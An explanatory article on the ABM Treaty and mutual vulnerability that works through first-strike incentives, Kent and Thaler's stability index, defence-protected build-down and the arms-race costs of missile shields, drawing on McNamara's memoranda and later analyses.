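# The ABM Treaty and the case for staying mutually vulnerable

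## What does mutual vulnerability mean?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to leave their countries almost undefended against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it stayed in force for almost thirty years. The argument for it is that a country that can shield itself from nuclear retaliation becomes more dangerous to its rival, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. The treaty preserved what strategists call mutual vulnerability, a condition in which each side can do unacceptable harm to the other and neither can prevent it. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to rival AI projects.

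Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that nine states still held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the United States and Russia owned some 83 per cent of these. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. These outside estimates have become harder to check since the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to declare their deployed forces expired in February 2026.

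### How the weapons survive an attack

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. The warhead then coasts through space on an arc, like a thrown stone, and falls back through the atmosphere onto its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Weapons meant for retaliation must therefore be able to withstand a hit, be somewhere the attacker cannot find them, or get away before the warheads land.

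Land-based missiles rely on the first method. They stand in silos, vertical concrete shafts with heavy lids. The United States has 450 silos at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota and keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A rival knows where every silo is, so the missile inside depends on the strength of the shaft to survive. Whether the shaft is strong enough depends on the power of the attacking warhead and how close it lands, so a silo becomes less safe as the other side's missiles improve. In late 1966 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, judged in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the SS-11, a small Soviet ICBM with rather poor accuracy, had little value against Minuteman silos and was essentially a weapon for retaliating against cities.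 Missiles have become far more accurate since then, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants the United States to keep its land-based missiles, holds in *America's Strategic Deterrent* that a hardened silo can survive anything short of multiple strikes with high-yield warheads.

Missile submarines are hard to attack because they hide underwater. In 1967 the United States had 41 of them, with 656 missile launchers, and most were under the sea at any given time. It now has 14, and in September 2022 their missiles carried 981 of the country's 1,420 deployed warheads, as counted under treaty rules. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called submarines and their missiles the "most survivable leg" of the force. That description applies to submarines on patrol, since one in harbour is as easy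 to destroy as any other ship.

Bombers parked on known airfields are easy to destroy, and their crews can save them only by taking off in time. The number on alert therefore matters more than the total number. In a separate *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara recommended keeping 43 per cent of the bomber force on alert, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted 53 per cent. He also asked the President to approve in principle a plan to disperse the aircraft so that a few warheads could not destroy them all on the ground.

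The United States built this mixture of silos, submarines and bombers, which Americans call the triad, in large part because each military service wanted a share of the nuclear arsenal. The Defense Department worked out later that the mixture helps the arsenal survive a surprise attack, because the three kinds of force have different weaknesses and an attacker who has found a way to destroy one still has to deal with the other two.

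### First strike and second strike

"First strike" can mean any first use of nuclear weapons. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara noted the ambiguity and used the term in strategists' narrower sense of a nuclear attack meant to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. An attack on every American silo, submarine base and bomber field within the same half hour would be a first strike in this sense, but a single bomb on one city would not, because the victim's forces would remain intact.

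Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. A warhead is a counterforce weapon if it is aimed at a silo in North Dakota rather than at Chicago. A first strike is counterforce on the largest scale, but a country that has already been attacked may also fire at the enemy's remaining silos.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. McNamara's figures for 1967 show how much of its arsenal a country could lose and still retaliate this way. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry. If a surprise attack had eliminated four out of every five alert weapons, about 440 would have been left, still more than 400, though some of those would have failed or been lost on the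 way.

McNamara drew a planning standard called assured destruction from this kind of arithmetic. It required the United States to be able at all times to destroy an attacker's society in retaliation, even after a surprise attack. When both sides can do this, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The standard depends on a judgement about how much destruction is enough to deter, which calculation alone cannot settle. McNamara admitted in the 1966 memorandum that nobody could answer this precisely, then proposed a figure, which censors have cut from the released text. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, the Joint Chiefs' summary of his views, records a further aim of limiting damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed. But he gave assured destruction first call on money and held that no amount of spending on protection could replace it.

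Two technologies complicated the picture in the 1960s. One was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at its own target. Engineers designed the Minuteman III to carry three, so ten missiles can threaten thirty silos or confront a defence with thirty warheads to shoot down. The United States later cut the load to one warhead per missile to meet treaty limits, and the 2010 review said that single-warhead ICBMs contribute to stability. An enemy must use at least one warhead to destroy each of them, which makes them unattractive targets. The limits ended in February 2026, and American experts are debating whether to put extra warheads back.

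The other was the ABM system, a network of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles built to stop warheads in flight. Nike-X, the American system of the mid-1960s, had two interceptors. Spartan, still being designed when McNamara wrote, was to meet warheads in space at distances of over 400 nautical miles, so that about a dozen batteries could give some cover to the entire country. Sprint was to be launched once the warheads were inside the atmosphere, climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, and protect an area about 25 miles in radius. An area defence, such as Spartan promised, shields cities or a whole country, while a point defence shields a small target, such as a field of silos ringed with Sprints. The type of interceptor doesn't always determine the type of defence, since the Joint Chiefs also wanted Sprints around 25 cities. The argument about stability depends on what is being defended.

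### Exposed cities, protected weapons

In the argument behind the 1972 treaty, "mutual vulnerability" meant that each country's cities should be exposed to attack but its retaliatory weapons should be safe.

Imagine a country that keeps all its nuclear weapons on two unguarded airfields. Its rival could disarm it in one morning and would have reason to consider doing so in a bad crisis. The country's own leaders, aware of this, would have reason to launch at the first doubtful radar signal rather than lose everything. Now put the same weapons in submarines at sea. The rival gains nothing by attacking them, and the owners can afford to wait and find out whether the signal was real. Protecting weapons calms both capitals. A shield over cities works differently, because it reduces what the other side can do in retaliation, and retaliation is what the other side relies on to avoid being attacked.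 (A shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the ragged remains of one, which is where the fear of a first strike comes in.)

McNamara made this distinction in 1966 when he listed five purposes for which the United States might build an ABM system. He rejected only one, the defence of American cities against a heavy Soviet attack. The Soviet Union needed an assured-destruction force as much as the United States did, he reasoned, and would enlarge its arsenal until it could threaten American cities as before. He was much more open to defending Minuteman silos. A limited deployment costing about $4 billion might, among other things, ensure that 200 to 300 of the missiles survived a heavy attack in the mid to late 1970s. That would have made a disarming strike on the silos less promising while leaving the Soviet ability to retaliate against American cities largely unchanged.

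McNamara was also willing to defend cities against China. The same limited system might hold American deaths from a Chinese missile attack below two million if China had 75 missiles, and perhaps to zero if it had no more than 25. His argument treated vulnerability as a relation between two particular rivals. He thought the United States had to accept it towards Moscow, but saw no such need towards Beijing as long as China's force was small. However, an interceptor built to stop one country's missiles may also work against another's, a difficulty that would return decades later.

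The treaty followed the distinction only roughly. It allowed a small point defence around a field of silos, and the United States later chose to keep one near Grand Forks, North Dakota. But it also allowed each side to guard its capital, and the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, which is a city of millions as well as a seat of command. American intelligence had concluded in 1966 that the Moscow system could deal with a numerically limited attack but not a very heavy one, so the exception did little to reduce Moscow's exposure.

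### A fact, a policy and a legal duty

People who argue about mutual vulnerability often mean different things by it. It can refer to the fact that neither side is able to physically protect itself, whatever it would prefer. The political scientist Robert Powell uses it this way when he describes mutual assured destruction as a "technological condition" that strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s saw coming. His *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) explains that this condition arises once both sides have forces that can survive a first strike.

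Mutual vulnerability can also be a policy, in which a government does not try to escape being vulnerable. Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of Defense under George W. Bush, told the Senate in 2001 that "a policy of intentional vulnerability" could let hostile states with a few missiles blackmail the West. Between 1972 and 2002, mutual vulnerability was also a legal duty. Under Article I of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full with an official commentary, each party agreed not to deploy ABM systems for a defence of its territory. According to the commentary, each country thereby "leaves unchallenged" the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

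The legal duty to stay vulnerable ended in June 2002, and the policy had ended before it, but mutual vulnerability remained a fact. When Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia could overcome any new missile defence, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) history of the treaty. He had political reasons to sound unworried, so his statement is weak evidence about the technology, but it does show that a government can lose the treaty and still claim that its deterrent works.

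Whether it is wise to stay vulnerable depends largely on whether a shield could work against a determined rival. If it could not, a government that declines to build one gives up little protection, and may save money and spare both sides some fear. If it could, the same restraint might lead to tens of millions more deaths in a war. McNamara estimated that without a shield, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. The larger of two Nike-X deployments would reduce that to about 10 million if the Soviet Union did not respond, but only to 75 million if it added 650 mobile missiles. He called the assumption of no response "most unrealistic". On his view, then, American vulnerability was a fact because the Soviet Union had the means and the will to maintain it, and a critic who wants to show that the policy was a mistake has to dispute either the means or the will.

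### The main dates

On 18 September 1967 McNamara warned in San Francisco that a heavy American shield would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles, and in the same speech he announced a light one directed at China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). The United States had by then begun to propose limits on ABM systems to the Soviet Union. Formal talks opened in November 1969. The two governments signed the treaty in May 1972, and it took effect that October. A 1974 protocol cut the permitted sites from two to one on each side. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that aimed to make a nationwide shield possible. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 13 December 2001, and it lapsed on 13 June 2002. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work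 on a new shield for the whole of the United States, now known as Golden Dome.

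## Why would a missile shield make a first strike more tempting?

Even a weak shield might stop the few missiles a rival has left after a surprise attack, so the shield's owner would suffer least by striking first.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each. The side that attacks first fires all of them and destroys 90 per cent of the other's weapons, and the victim fires back with the 100 it has left. Without shields, a country is hit by 100 warheads if it strikes first and 1,000 if it strikes second.

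If each side has 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 100, a country that fires everything in a first strike gets 900 warheads through. If that strike still destroys 90 per cent of the victim's weapons, the victim has only 100 warheads left to fire back, and the attacker's shield stops them all.

Striking first saves a country 900 warheads with or without shields, but shields can also stop the 100 that would still land. Those matter most because the first hundred warheads to land do far more damage than the last hundred, since an attacker aims them at the biggest cities. Suppose that 100 warheads destroy 40 per cent of what a country values, and that 900 or 1,000 destroy about 90 per cent. Without shields, leaders who strike first lose that 40 per cent, which should deter almost anyone, while with shields they can hope to lose nothing.

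Leaders in a bad crisis must also weigh the risk of waiting. If *p* is the probability that the rival will attack, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × 90 per cent. Without shields, striking first is the smaller loss only if *p* is above 40/90, or about 44 per cent. With shields, it is the smaller loss whenever *p* is above zero. A government that put the chance of attack at 5 per cent would therefore have reason to strike first if both sides had shields, but not if neither did.

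The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side a second reason to strike. Even a government that wants nothing from a war may worry that its rival will attack, now that the rival could escape punishment. That worry raises *p*, which makes striking first look better. The rival knows this and has to raise its own estimate too. The economist Thomas Schelling described the incentive in 1960 as "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who spent years trying to measure the problem at the research organisation RAND, quotes him in his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008).

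Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The physicist Steve Fetter adds in *Strategic Defenses* (1994) that this must hold even when the risk of nuclear war appears high.

Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, turned the same reasoning into a game. Two equal sides without shields each have 500 missiles that the other can destroy and 250 that it cannot, and both keep adding warheads to the vulnerable ones. Each outcome gets a score that combines the damage a side suffers with the damage it wanted to inflict and did not, so lower is better. Peace scores 0.38 for an aggressive government, because it leaves the damage that government wanted to inflict undone. At about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, the score for striking first falls to the same level. A side that gets the first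 chance to strike then takes it, even though striking is hardly better than peace, because it expects the other side to strike if it holds back.

Canavan also found that both sides may avoid a crisis because neither knows beforehand which of them will get the first chance to strike. At five warheads per missile, the modelled cost is 0.33 for the side that strikes first and 0.74 for the side that strikes second. At even odds, the expected cost of a confrontation is about 0.54, well above the cost of peace. A side gains from entering one only if it is about 88 per cent sure of going first. This uncertainty does little to prevent a strike once a crisis has started and one side has the chance to launch one.

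### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on what the first strike can destroy and what the shield covers. In the table, each side always has 1,000 warheads, and one or two other factors change at a time.

| Forces and shields | Warheads landing on a country that strikes first | Warheads landing on a country that strikes second |
|---|---|---|
| No shields | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each side's shield stops 100 | 0 | 900 |
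| The same shields, with 500 warheads per side safe at sea | 450 | 900 |
| Only this country has a shield, which stops 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Only its rival has that shield | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each side's shield stops 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No city shields, but silo defences that stop 500 | 550 | up to 1,000 |

Submarines remove most of the temptation to strike first. If half of each side's warheads are at sea, 550 survive a first strike and 450 of those get past the shield, enough that no sane government would consider the war a success.

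If only one country has a shield, that country has the same temptation to strike first as before. The undefended country still takes 100 warheads if it strikes first and 1,000 if it strikes second. But its rival could now attack and escape unharmed, so it has to treat waiting as riskier. If the shield could stop all 1,000 warheads, its owner would be unharmed and the other country ruined whoever fired first, so neither would have a reason to hurry. This is crisis stability only in a narrow sense, because the undefended country would have lost its deterrent and would have every reason to build more weapons.

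Two near-perfect shields would remove the temptation to strike first, but nobody can build one quickly, and partial shields favor the side that strikes first. If each shield could stop 500 warheads, a first strike of 1,000 would land 500, while the attacker's shield would stop all of the retaliation. Even if each shield could stop 950, 50 warheads would reach the side struck first and none would reach the attacker.

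Point defence of silos makes a first strike less tempting, because it saves weapons that the victim can fire back. Fetter calculated what would happen if Russia fired one SS-25 warhead at each of the 500 American Minuteman III silos, given the warhead's power and accuracy, the silo's strength and the reliability of both missiles. With his figures, each shot has about a 74 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and 110 of the 500 missiles survive in working order. By the same formula, a point defence that stopped half of the incoming warheads would leave about 270.

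Supporters of missile defence argued in the 1980s that it could discourage a first strike. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* (1985) said that silos are easier to defend than cities and that defending them would lower Soviet hopes for a surprise attack. The foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* went further and blamed crisis instability on the absence of defences, because a country with exposed missiles must think about launching them quickly. That is a good reason to protect missiles, but it is not a reason to protect cities.

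### Why retaliation is easier to stop

The example assumes that a shield can stop 100 warheads in any circumstances. Fetter argued that a real shield would stop many more warheads in a retaliatory strike than in the small, sudden attack it was designed for. He examined an American proposal from the early 1990s to put about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and several hundred more on the ground. The shield was meant to stop a few missiles launched by accident, by a rogue commander or by a smaller country. To do that reliably, it had to be able to stop at least 99% of up to 100 warheads from a single submarine.

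Part of the explanation is geographical. The orbiting interceptors circle the whole earth, and only those near a launch site can reach a missile while its engines are still burning. Many more interceptors are therefore in range when a country retaliates from bases spread across its territory than when missiles rise from one spot. For Russia's land-based missiles, the number is about six times as high.

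An attacker can also choose when to strike and launch all its missiles at once, but a country that has just lost most of its forces probably cannot. Its submarines would fire over a longer period, giving fresh interceptors time to orbit into range. Fetter estimated that the orbiting layer could destroy eight to sixteen times as many submarine missiles in a retaliation as in the attack it was built to stop.

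Finally, the defender can spread its interceptors more thinly. An interceptor with a 54 per cent chance of hitting its target is not good enough when one failure could mean the loss of New York. Firing three raises the chance to 90 per cent, and two such layers raise it to 99 per cent. When hundreds of warheads are coming, the defender can instead fire one interceptor at each, which destroys more warheads even though more get through. In Fetter's simple illustration, a system able to destroy 99 warheads out of 100 could destroy as many as 320 out of 600.

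He then estimated what would happen if one side attacked while the other's forces were at normal peacetime readiness. Of the 1,100 American warheads that survived a Russian first strike, only 130 would get past a shield of this kind. Of the 830 Russian warheads that survived an American one, fewer than 30 would. Russian retaliation might kill 5 to 10 million Americans, compared with 60 to 100 million without the shield.

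However, if a crisis had already led both sides to put their forces on alert, either could still kill 50 to 100 million people in the other country. The shield therefore weakened deterrence most in a surprise attack during peacetime, which most analysts consider implausible. Fetter answered that a government might keep its forces at low readiness even in a crisis, as Nikita Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. His figures also assume that each layer of the shield works nine times out of ten, which he called highly ambitious. A less effective shield would let more of the retaliation through and make the first strike less attractive.

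### Kent and Thaler's index

American analysts had been calculating the results of surprise attacks since at least 1958, when *Stability*, a government paper, set out a simple mathematical model of attack and retaliation. In the 1980s Kent and two research assistants at RAND, Randall DeValk and David Thaler, looked for a single number that could compare one set of forces with another. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis might compare how badly they would fare if they struck first or second, and that the calculation had to include both countries. He was unhappy with the usual approach to deterrence, which compared the Soviet Union's losses in a nuclear war with peace.

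The method begins with the two arsenals and their readiness. A first striker attacks the easiest targets first, starting with submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. It searches for submarines at sea last, because that uses many warheads for little return. The result is the number of weapons each side has left to fire at the other's "value", by which Kent meant its population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. A curve for each country shows how much damage those weapons would do, with each additional weapon adding less. The curves differ because American value was more concentrated. Two thousand weapons could destroy 80 per cent of it but only about 55 per cent of the Soviet Union's.

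Each side's cost in a war is then:

cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side)

Damage is a fraction between 0 and 1. The second term counts a side's failure to damage its enemy as a loss, but with only 0.3 times the weight of the first term, on the assumption that governments care more about saving their own country. Kent chose this weight by judgement, and the method works with other values.

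There are four costs in all, because each side can go first or second. The index combines them:

index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

An index of 1 means neither side can reduce its losses by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side would suffer no losses if it struck first. If peace is assumed to involve no losses, each of the two ratios is the probability of attack above which a side's expected losses are smaller from striking first than from waiting. This is the same threshold as in the worked example.

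Applied to that example, the formula gives a cost of 0.43 for going first without shields and 1.08 for going second. The ratio is about 0.4 for each country, and the index is 0.16. With shields that stop 100 warheads the costs are 0.03 and 1.20, and the index falls to less than 0.001. If half the warheads are safe at sea, and the 450 that get past the shield destroy 80 per cent of the target country, the index is about 0.75 even with the shields in place. (Kent's own method is more careful, since it leaves out the warheads an attacker spends on silos and airfields before it counts the damage to everything else.)

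American and Soviet forces of the time were fairly stable by this measure, because both sides could retaliate heavily even from normal readiness. How each side based its weapons mattered more than how many it had. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, warned that cuts alone might make a first strike more attractive. For example, a country that scrapped submarines without sending a larger share of the rest to sea would lose some of its safest weapons. They also noticed, but decided not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on arms control could improve stability, since an enemy cannot destroy missiles it cannot find.

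To add shields, Kent gave each country a "defence potential", the number of missile warheads it could subtract from an attack. In one of his invented cases, equal shields have unequal effects. Each side can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 in total, with 5,000 accurate enough to destroy silos, and 1,200 of those get through in a first strike. The United States then has 3,800 warheads left, all of which the Soviet shield can stop. If the United States strikes first with its 1,500 silo-killing warheads, none gets through, and 3,200 Soviet warheads land in return. The Soviet Union can therefore survive only if it strikes first. Kent called this "conditional survival", the same trap as in the worked example.

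Kent and Thaler calculated the index for many combinations of shields, assuming forces like those of 1989. It was fairly high if neither side had a shield, if both had very large ones, or if only one side did. It fell into what they called a sinkhole when both sides had shields of intermediate size, centred on an American shield able to stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and a Soviet one able to stop 2,000 to 5,000. Kent recalled that when he showed the chart to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the official pointed near the middle of the sinkhole and said that was where they wanted to be.

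In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that stability was robust at the time, but that nationwide shields would generally erode it if either superpower built them to compete with the other's missiles. They thought a smaller shield might be able to deal with accidental launches, unauthorised launches and attacks by third countries without eroding stability, though the first stage of the planned American system seemed to them larger than that. They also concluded that any attempt to move from a world dominated by missiles to one dominated by defences would require effective bomber forces on both sides.

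Bombers matter in the transition because a missile shield does not stop aircraft, so they can still retaliate when most missiles no longer get through. The United States had many bombers and kept some of them ready to fly, but the Soviet Union had fewer and kept them at low readiness. An American shield was therefore an especially serious threat to Soviet retaliation, and the drop in stability was larger on that side of the chart.

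A small shield looks less harmless in Fetter's analysis, where a system built for only 100 warheads could stop most of a retaliation. The difference is partly due to the size of the arsenals. Kent and Thaler studied the forces of the late 1980s, when each superpower had many thousands of warheads, while Fetter wrote after large cuts and anticipated more. He thought that if each side had only 500 warheads, a limited shield might stop the entire retaliation. A shield that is harmless when arsenals are large may therefore become dangerous as the two sides disarm.

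### What the index leaves out

Kent used the term "crisis instability" for a wider problem that included stress, bad information and wrong guesses about an enemy's intentions. He did not think anyone could quantify it. His index covers only the part that comes from the weapons and their readiness. Yet RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, the 1989 report on the method, defines the condition by how each superpower perceives the other's motives, and those perceptions depend on politics. The index would be the same for two friendly governments as for two on the edge of war if their forces were the same. A false alarm could also convince one government that an attack was coming without changing the index.

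Sending submarines to sea and getting bombers ready to take off improves the index, because an enemy can destroy fewer of them. Kent recommended that both governments learn to see such steps as stabilising when taken early in a crisis. Fetter worried that higher readiness would mean more accidents and more chances for misunderstanding, and he supposed that Khrushchev had avoided it in 1962 for fear of making war more likely. Both may be right. An alert makes waiting safer, but it can also look like preparation for an attack, which the index doesn't measure.

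Multiplying the two ratios also hides which side is more tempted to strike first. An index of about 0.18 could mean that both ratios are near 0.42, or that one is 0.9 and the other 0.2. In the second case, one government is content to wait while the other is under great pressure to strike. Kent used the index to compare forces and did not claim that any particular value was safe.

Canavan pointed out that a government cannot measure precisely how much its rival thinks it would lose by striking first, or how much that rival wants to do damage, and so may strike too early or too late. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) models how leaders reach decisions. This is closer to how a war might start, but such models need assumptions about people that are harder to check than a count of silos.

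### Protecting missiles and then cutting them

Some people who accepted the danger of surprise attack still favoured defences. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had long wanted to combine them with disarmament, which put him at odds with most American strategists. He called his plan "defence-protected build-down", and *Alvin Weinberg and averting nuclear war* (1985) predicted that it would be influential because President Reagan had reopened the debate over shields.

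*A model of defense-protected build-down* (1989) describes how two superpowers could reduce their missile forces by protecting them better. In the model, each side first strengthens the defences around its own strategic missiles. The two then take turns cutting their forces, and each keeps the same "level of deterrence" at every step. One side can begin alone because its better defences make up for the missiles it gives up.

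The earlier example shows how far this might go. Suppose deterrence requires that 100 warheads survive a first strike. Each side puts interceptors around its silos that can stop 500 incoming warheads, and every ten that get through destroy nine weapons on the ground. The first country to make cuts can go from 1,000 warheads to 550, since a full attack would destroy 450 and leave 100. Its rival then faces only 550 warheads, of which 50 would get through, so it can cut to 145. The first country's interceptors can stop all 145, so it can cut to 100, and the rival can follow. Both have then given up nine-tenths of their warheads and can still retaliate with 100.

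The defences also make cheating less rewarding. If one side secretly kept 400 extra warheads, it would have 500 in total, but none could reach the other side's silos. Without interceptors, those 500 warheads could destroy nearly all of a 100-warhead force.

But each side now has interceptors for 500 warheads and faces only 100. If it could use them to protect its cities, it could stop all 100, even without destroying any in a first strike. The plan therefore needs defences that stay around the missiles and would be of little use elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs had wanted Sprint interceptors around cities as well as silos, so a promise about where interceptors will go may not be enough.

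Fetter's argument that deep cuts and limited nationwide shields are incompatible is an objection to Weinberg's build-down, but it does not rule out short-range defences that protect only silos. Kent's calculations also give the build-down some support. Better protection of each side's weapons would narrow the range of shield sizes at which a first strike would be advantageous, making the transition to a world in which both sides were defended safer. Both Weinberg's plan and the case for leaving cities exposed therefore support protecting the missiles. The build-down would fail if either side could quickly extend that protection to its cities.

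## Can a leaky shield still raise the danger?

A shield that lets many warheads through can raise the danger of nuclear war even when neither side is considering a first strike. The rival may build more missiles to make sure enough get through. The shield's owner may also take bigger risks in a crisis, because a missile attack seems less terrible than before.

### The rival builds more missiles

Strategists speak of "arms-race stability" when neither side has reason to build more weapons in response to the other. Robert McNamara believed that a heavy shield over American cities would destroy this stability. He explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 25 June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused". McNamara made the argument publicly in a speech in San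 Francisco that September. He also used the speech to announce a light shield against China, but Hensley (1967), a reporter, noted that he spent four-fifths of it on the Soviet Union. He argued that an ABM race between the two countries would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and leave the strategic balance unchanged.

McNamara argued that if a heavy American shield put Soviet retaliation in doubt, Soviet leaders would want to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage", as the U.S. Department of Defense quoted him. The United States would then face more warheads and have to enlarge its shield or its own arsenal, and the Soviet Union would have to respond again. He called this cycle the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He told senators the same year that the country could afford a $40 billion system, but that "the Soviets would take action to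 offset it", according to *U.S. NUCLEAR POWER*, a newspaper report of his testimony on Papers Past.

McNamara had already worked out one round of this race in his 1966 memorandum to President Johnson. He assumed that Moscow would plan for having to retaliate after an American first strike. Without a shield, that retaliation would kill about 80 million Americans in 1976. A lighter version of the Nike-X system, with short-range interceptors around 25 cities, would cut the toll to 15 million. A heavier one, with interceptors around 50 cities, would cut it to 5 million. The Soviet Union could then bring the toll back up to 75 million by adding 200 mobile missiles against the lighter shield, or to 70 million by adding 650 against the heavier one.

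The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought some protection was better than none. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that a full ABM system might save 50 to 80 million American lives in an all-out war, according to Time's *THE ABM*. By McNamara's figures for a Soviet first strike, the heavier shield would save 90 million lives if Moscow did not respond to it but only 25 million if it did, so much of the disagreement was about what Moscow would do. Even 25 million lives is an enormous number, so McNamara's claim that the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense" makes sense only if a war that killed 75 million Americans would be as unthinkable as one that killed 100 million.

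### What it costs to beat a shield

One way to judge such a race is to compare what each side pays for its next step:

cost ratio = cost of stopping one more warhead ÷ cost of adding one more warhead

If the ratio is above 1, the attacker can cancel an improvement in the shield for less than the defender paid for it. If it is below 1, the defender can keep up.

Suppose an interceptor costs $4 million, including its share of the radars, and the defender fires three at each warhead, for a total of $12 million. If the rival can add a warhead for $6 million, the ratio of the defender's cost to the rival's is 2. A hundred extra warheads would cost the rival $600 million and the defender $1.2 billion.

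Suppose the rival adds a decoy to each warhead for another $500,000, and the defender cannot tell them apart on radar. The defender has to fire at both, so it spends $24 million against the rival's $6.5 million, a ratio of about 3.7. But this ratio can change with technology. If interceptors cost only $1 million each, the defender could stop a warhead without a decoy for $3 million, half of what the rival paid for the warhead.

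The next interceptor can also cost much more or less than the average one, because a shield needs expensive radars before it can stop anything, and more of them once the existing radars can't handle additional interceptors. McNamara put the lighter Nike-X deployment at $9.9 billion, including $6.5 billion for radars. The heavier deployment would add 6,200 short-range Sprint interceptors. The missiles themselves would cost about $2.4 billion, or roughly $400,000 each. The extra radars and nuclear warheads they needed would bring the cost of the expansion to $9.5 billion, or about $1.5 million per interceptor.

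What the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset an American shield depended on how many American deaths Moscow thought it had to threaten to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, it could offset the shield for a quarter of what the shield cost. At 44 million, the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. McNamara also warned that his figures for Nike-X might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. If the true American cost was double his estimate, the Soviet Union would spend less than the United States even at 66 million, provided its own missiles did not cost more than expected.

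His case therefore did not depend on missiles always being cheaper than interceptors. He was virtually certain that Soviet leaders would keep their deterrent, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may spend more than its rival. Cheaper interceptors would make a shield affordable, but would not guarantee that the other side stopped trying to overcome it.

### Preparing for what a shield may become

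New missiles take years to develop, so a government that waits until its rival has finished a shield may respond too late. If Johnson had ordered Nike-X in January 1967, the lighter deployment would have been complete only in the 1974 budget year and the heavier one a year later. Soviet planners would have had to choose a response long before they knew how well the interceptors worked or how many more the United States would build.

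American planners in the 1960s had to plan for Soviet missile defences they were unsure about. In December 1965 Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the National Security Council staff, summarised the intelligence on those defences for the White House. He saw no realistic threat, but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared", according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. A year later the Soviet Union was building six interceptor complexes around Moscow, with 96 launchers in total, and the "Tallinn" system across the north-west of the country. American intelligence could not agree whether Tallinn was for shooting down missiles or aircraft. McNamara admitted that his knowledge was sketchy, but held that the United States must plan as if the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s.

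The United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on "penetration aids", devices such as decoys that help warheads get through a defence. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a declassified Pentagon budget memorandum, explains that the development programmes would let the United States deploy such aids, if needed, within the warning time that intelligence could give of a Soviet ABM system. McNamara had also sped up work on the Poseidon submarine missile and approved the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. He described these as a hedge against a greater Soviet threat than intelligence expected, one that included a full ABM system and several warheads on each large missile.

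In his San Francisco speech, McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". This is a sensible rule for a country that might be destroyed if it guessed wrong. But if two countries follow it, each will prepare for a bigger shield than the other has built, and then see the other's preparations as a new threat. Fetter thought that a shield could slow or reverse cuts in nuclear arsenals just by appearing able to cancel an opponent's deterrent.

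Soviet planners also had good reason to doubt that a light American shield would stay light. McNamara predicted that places with little protection, such as Alaska, Tampa, Birmingham and Sacramento, would complain that their taxes were defending New York and Washington. Critics would add that the United States planned its missiles against the greatest possible Soviet threat, and would ask why it should plan its defences against a lesser one. He expected a system that started at $10 or $20 billion to grow into one costing about $40 billion over ten years.

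A country that overestimates its rival's shield can leave everyone worse off. Suppose it wants to be able to land 100 warheads in retaliation and expects the shield to stop 500. It builds up from 100 survivable warheads to 600. If the shield stops only 100, then 500 warheads land, five times as many as if nobody had built a shield. McNamara acknowledged that deaths on both sides could be considerably higher than his estimates if the ABM systems performed worse than his technical staff assumed.

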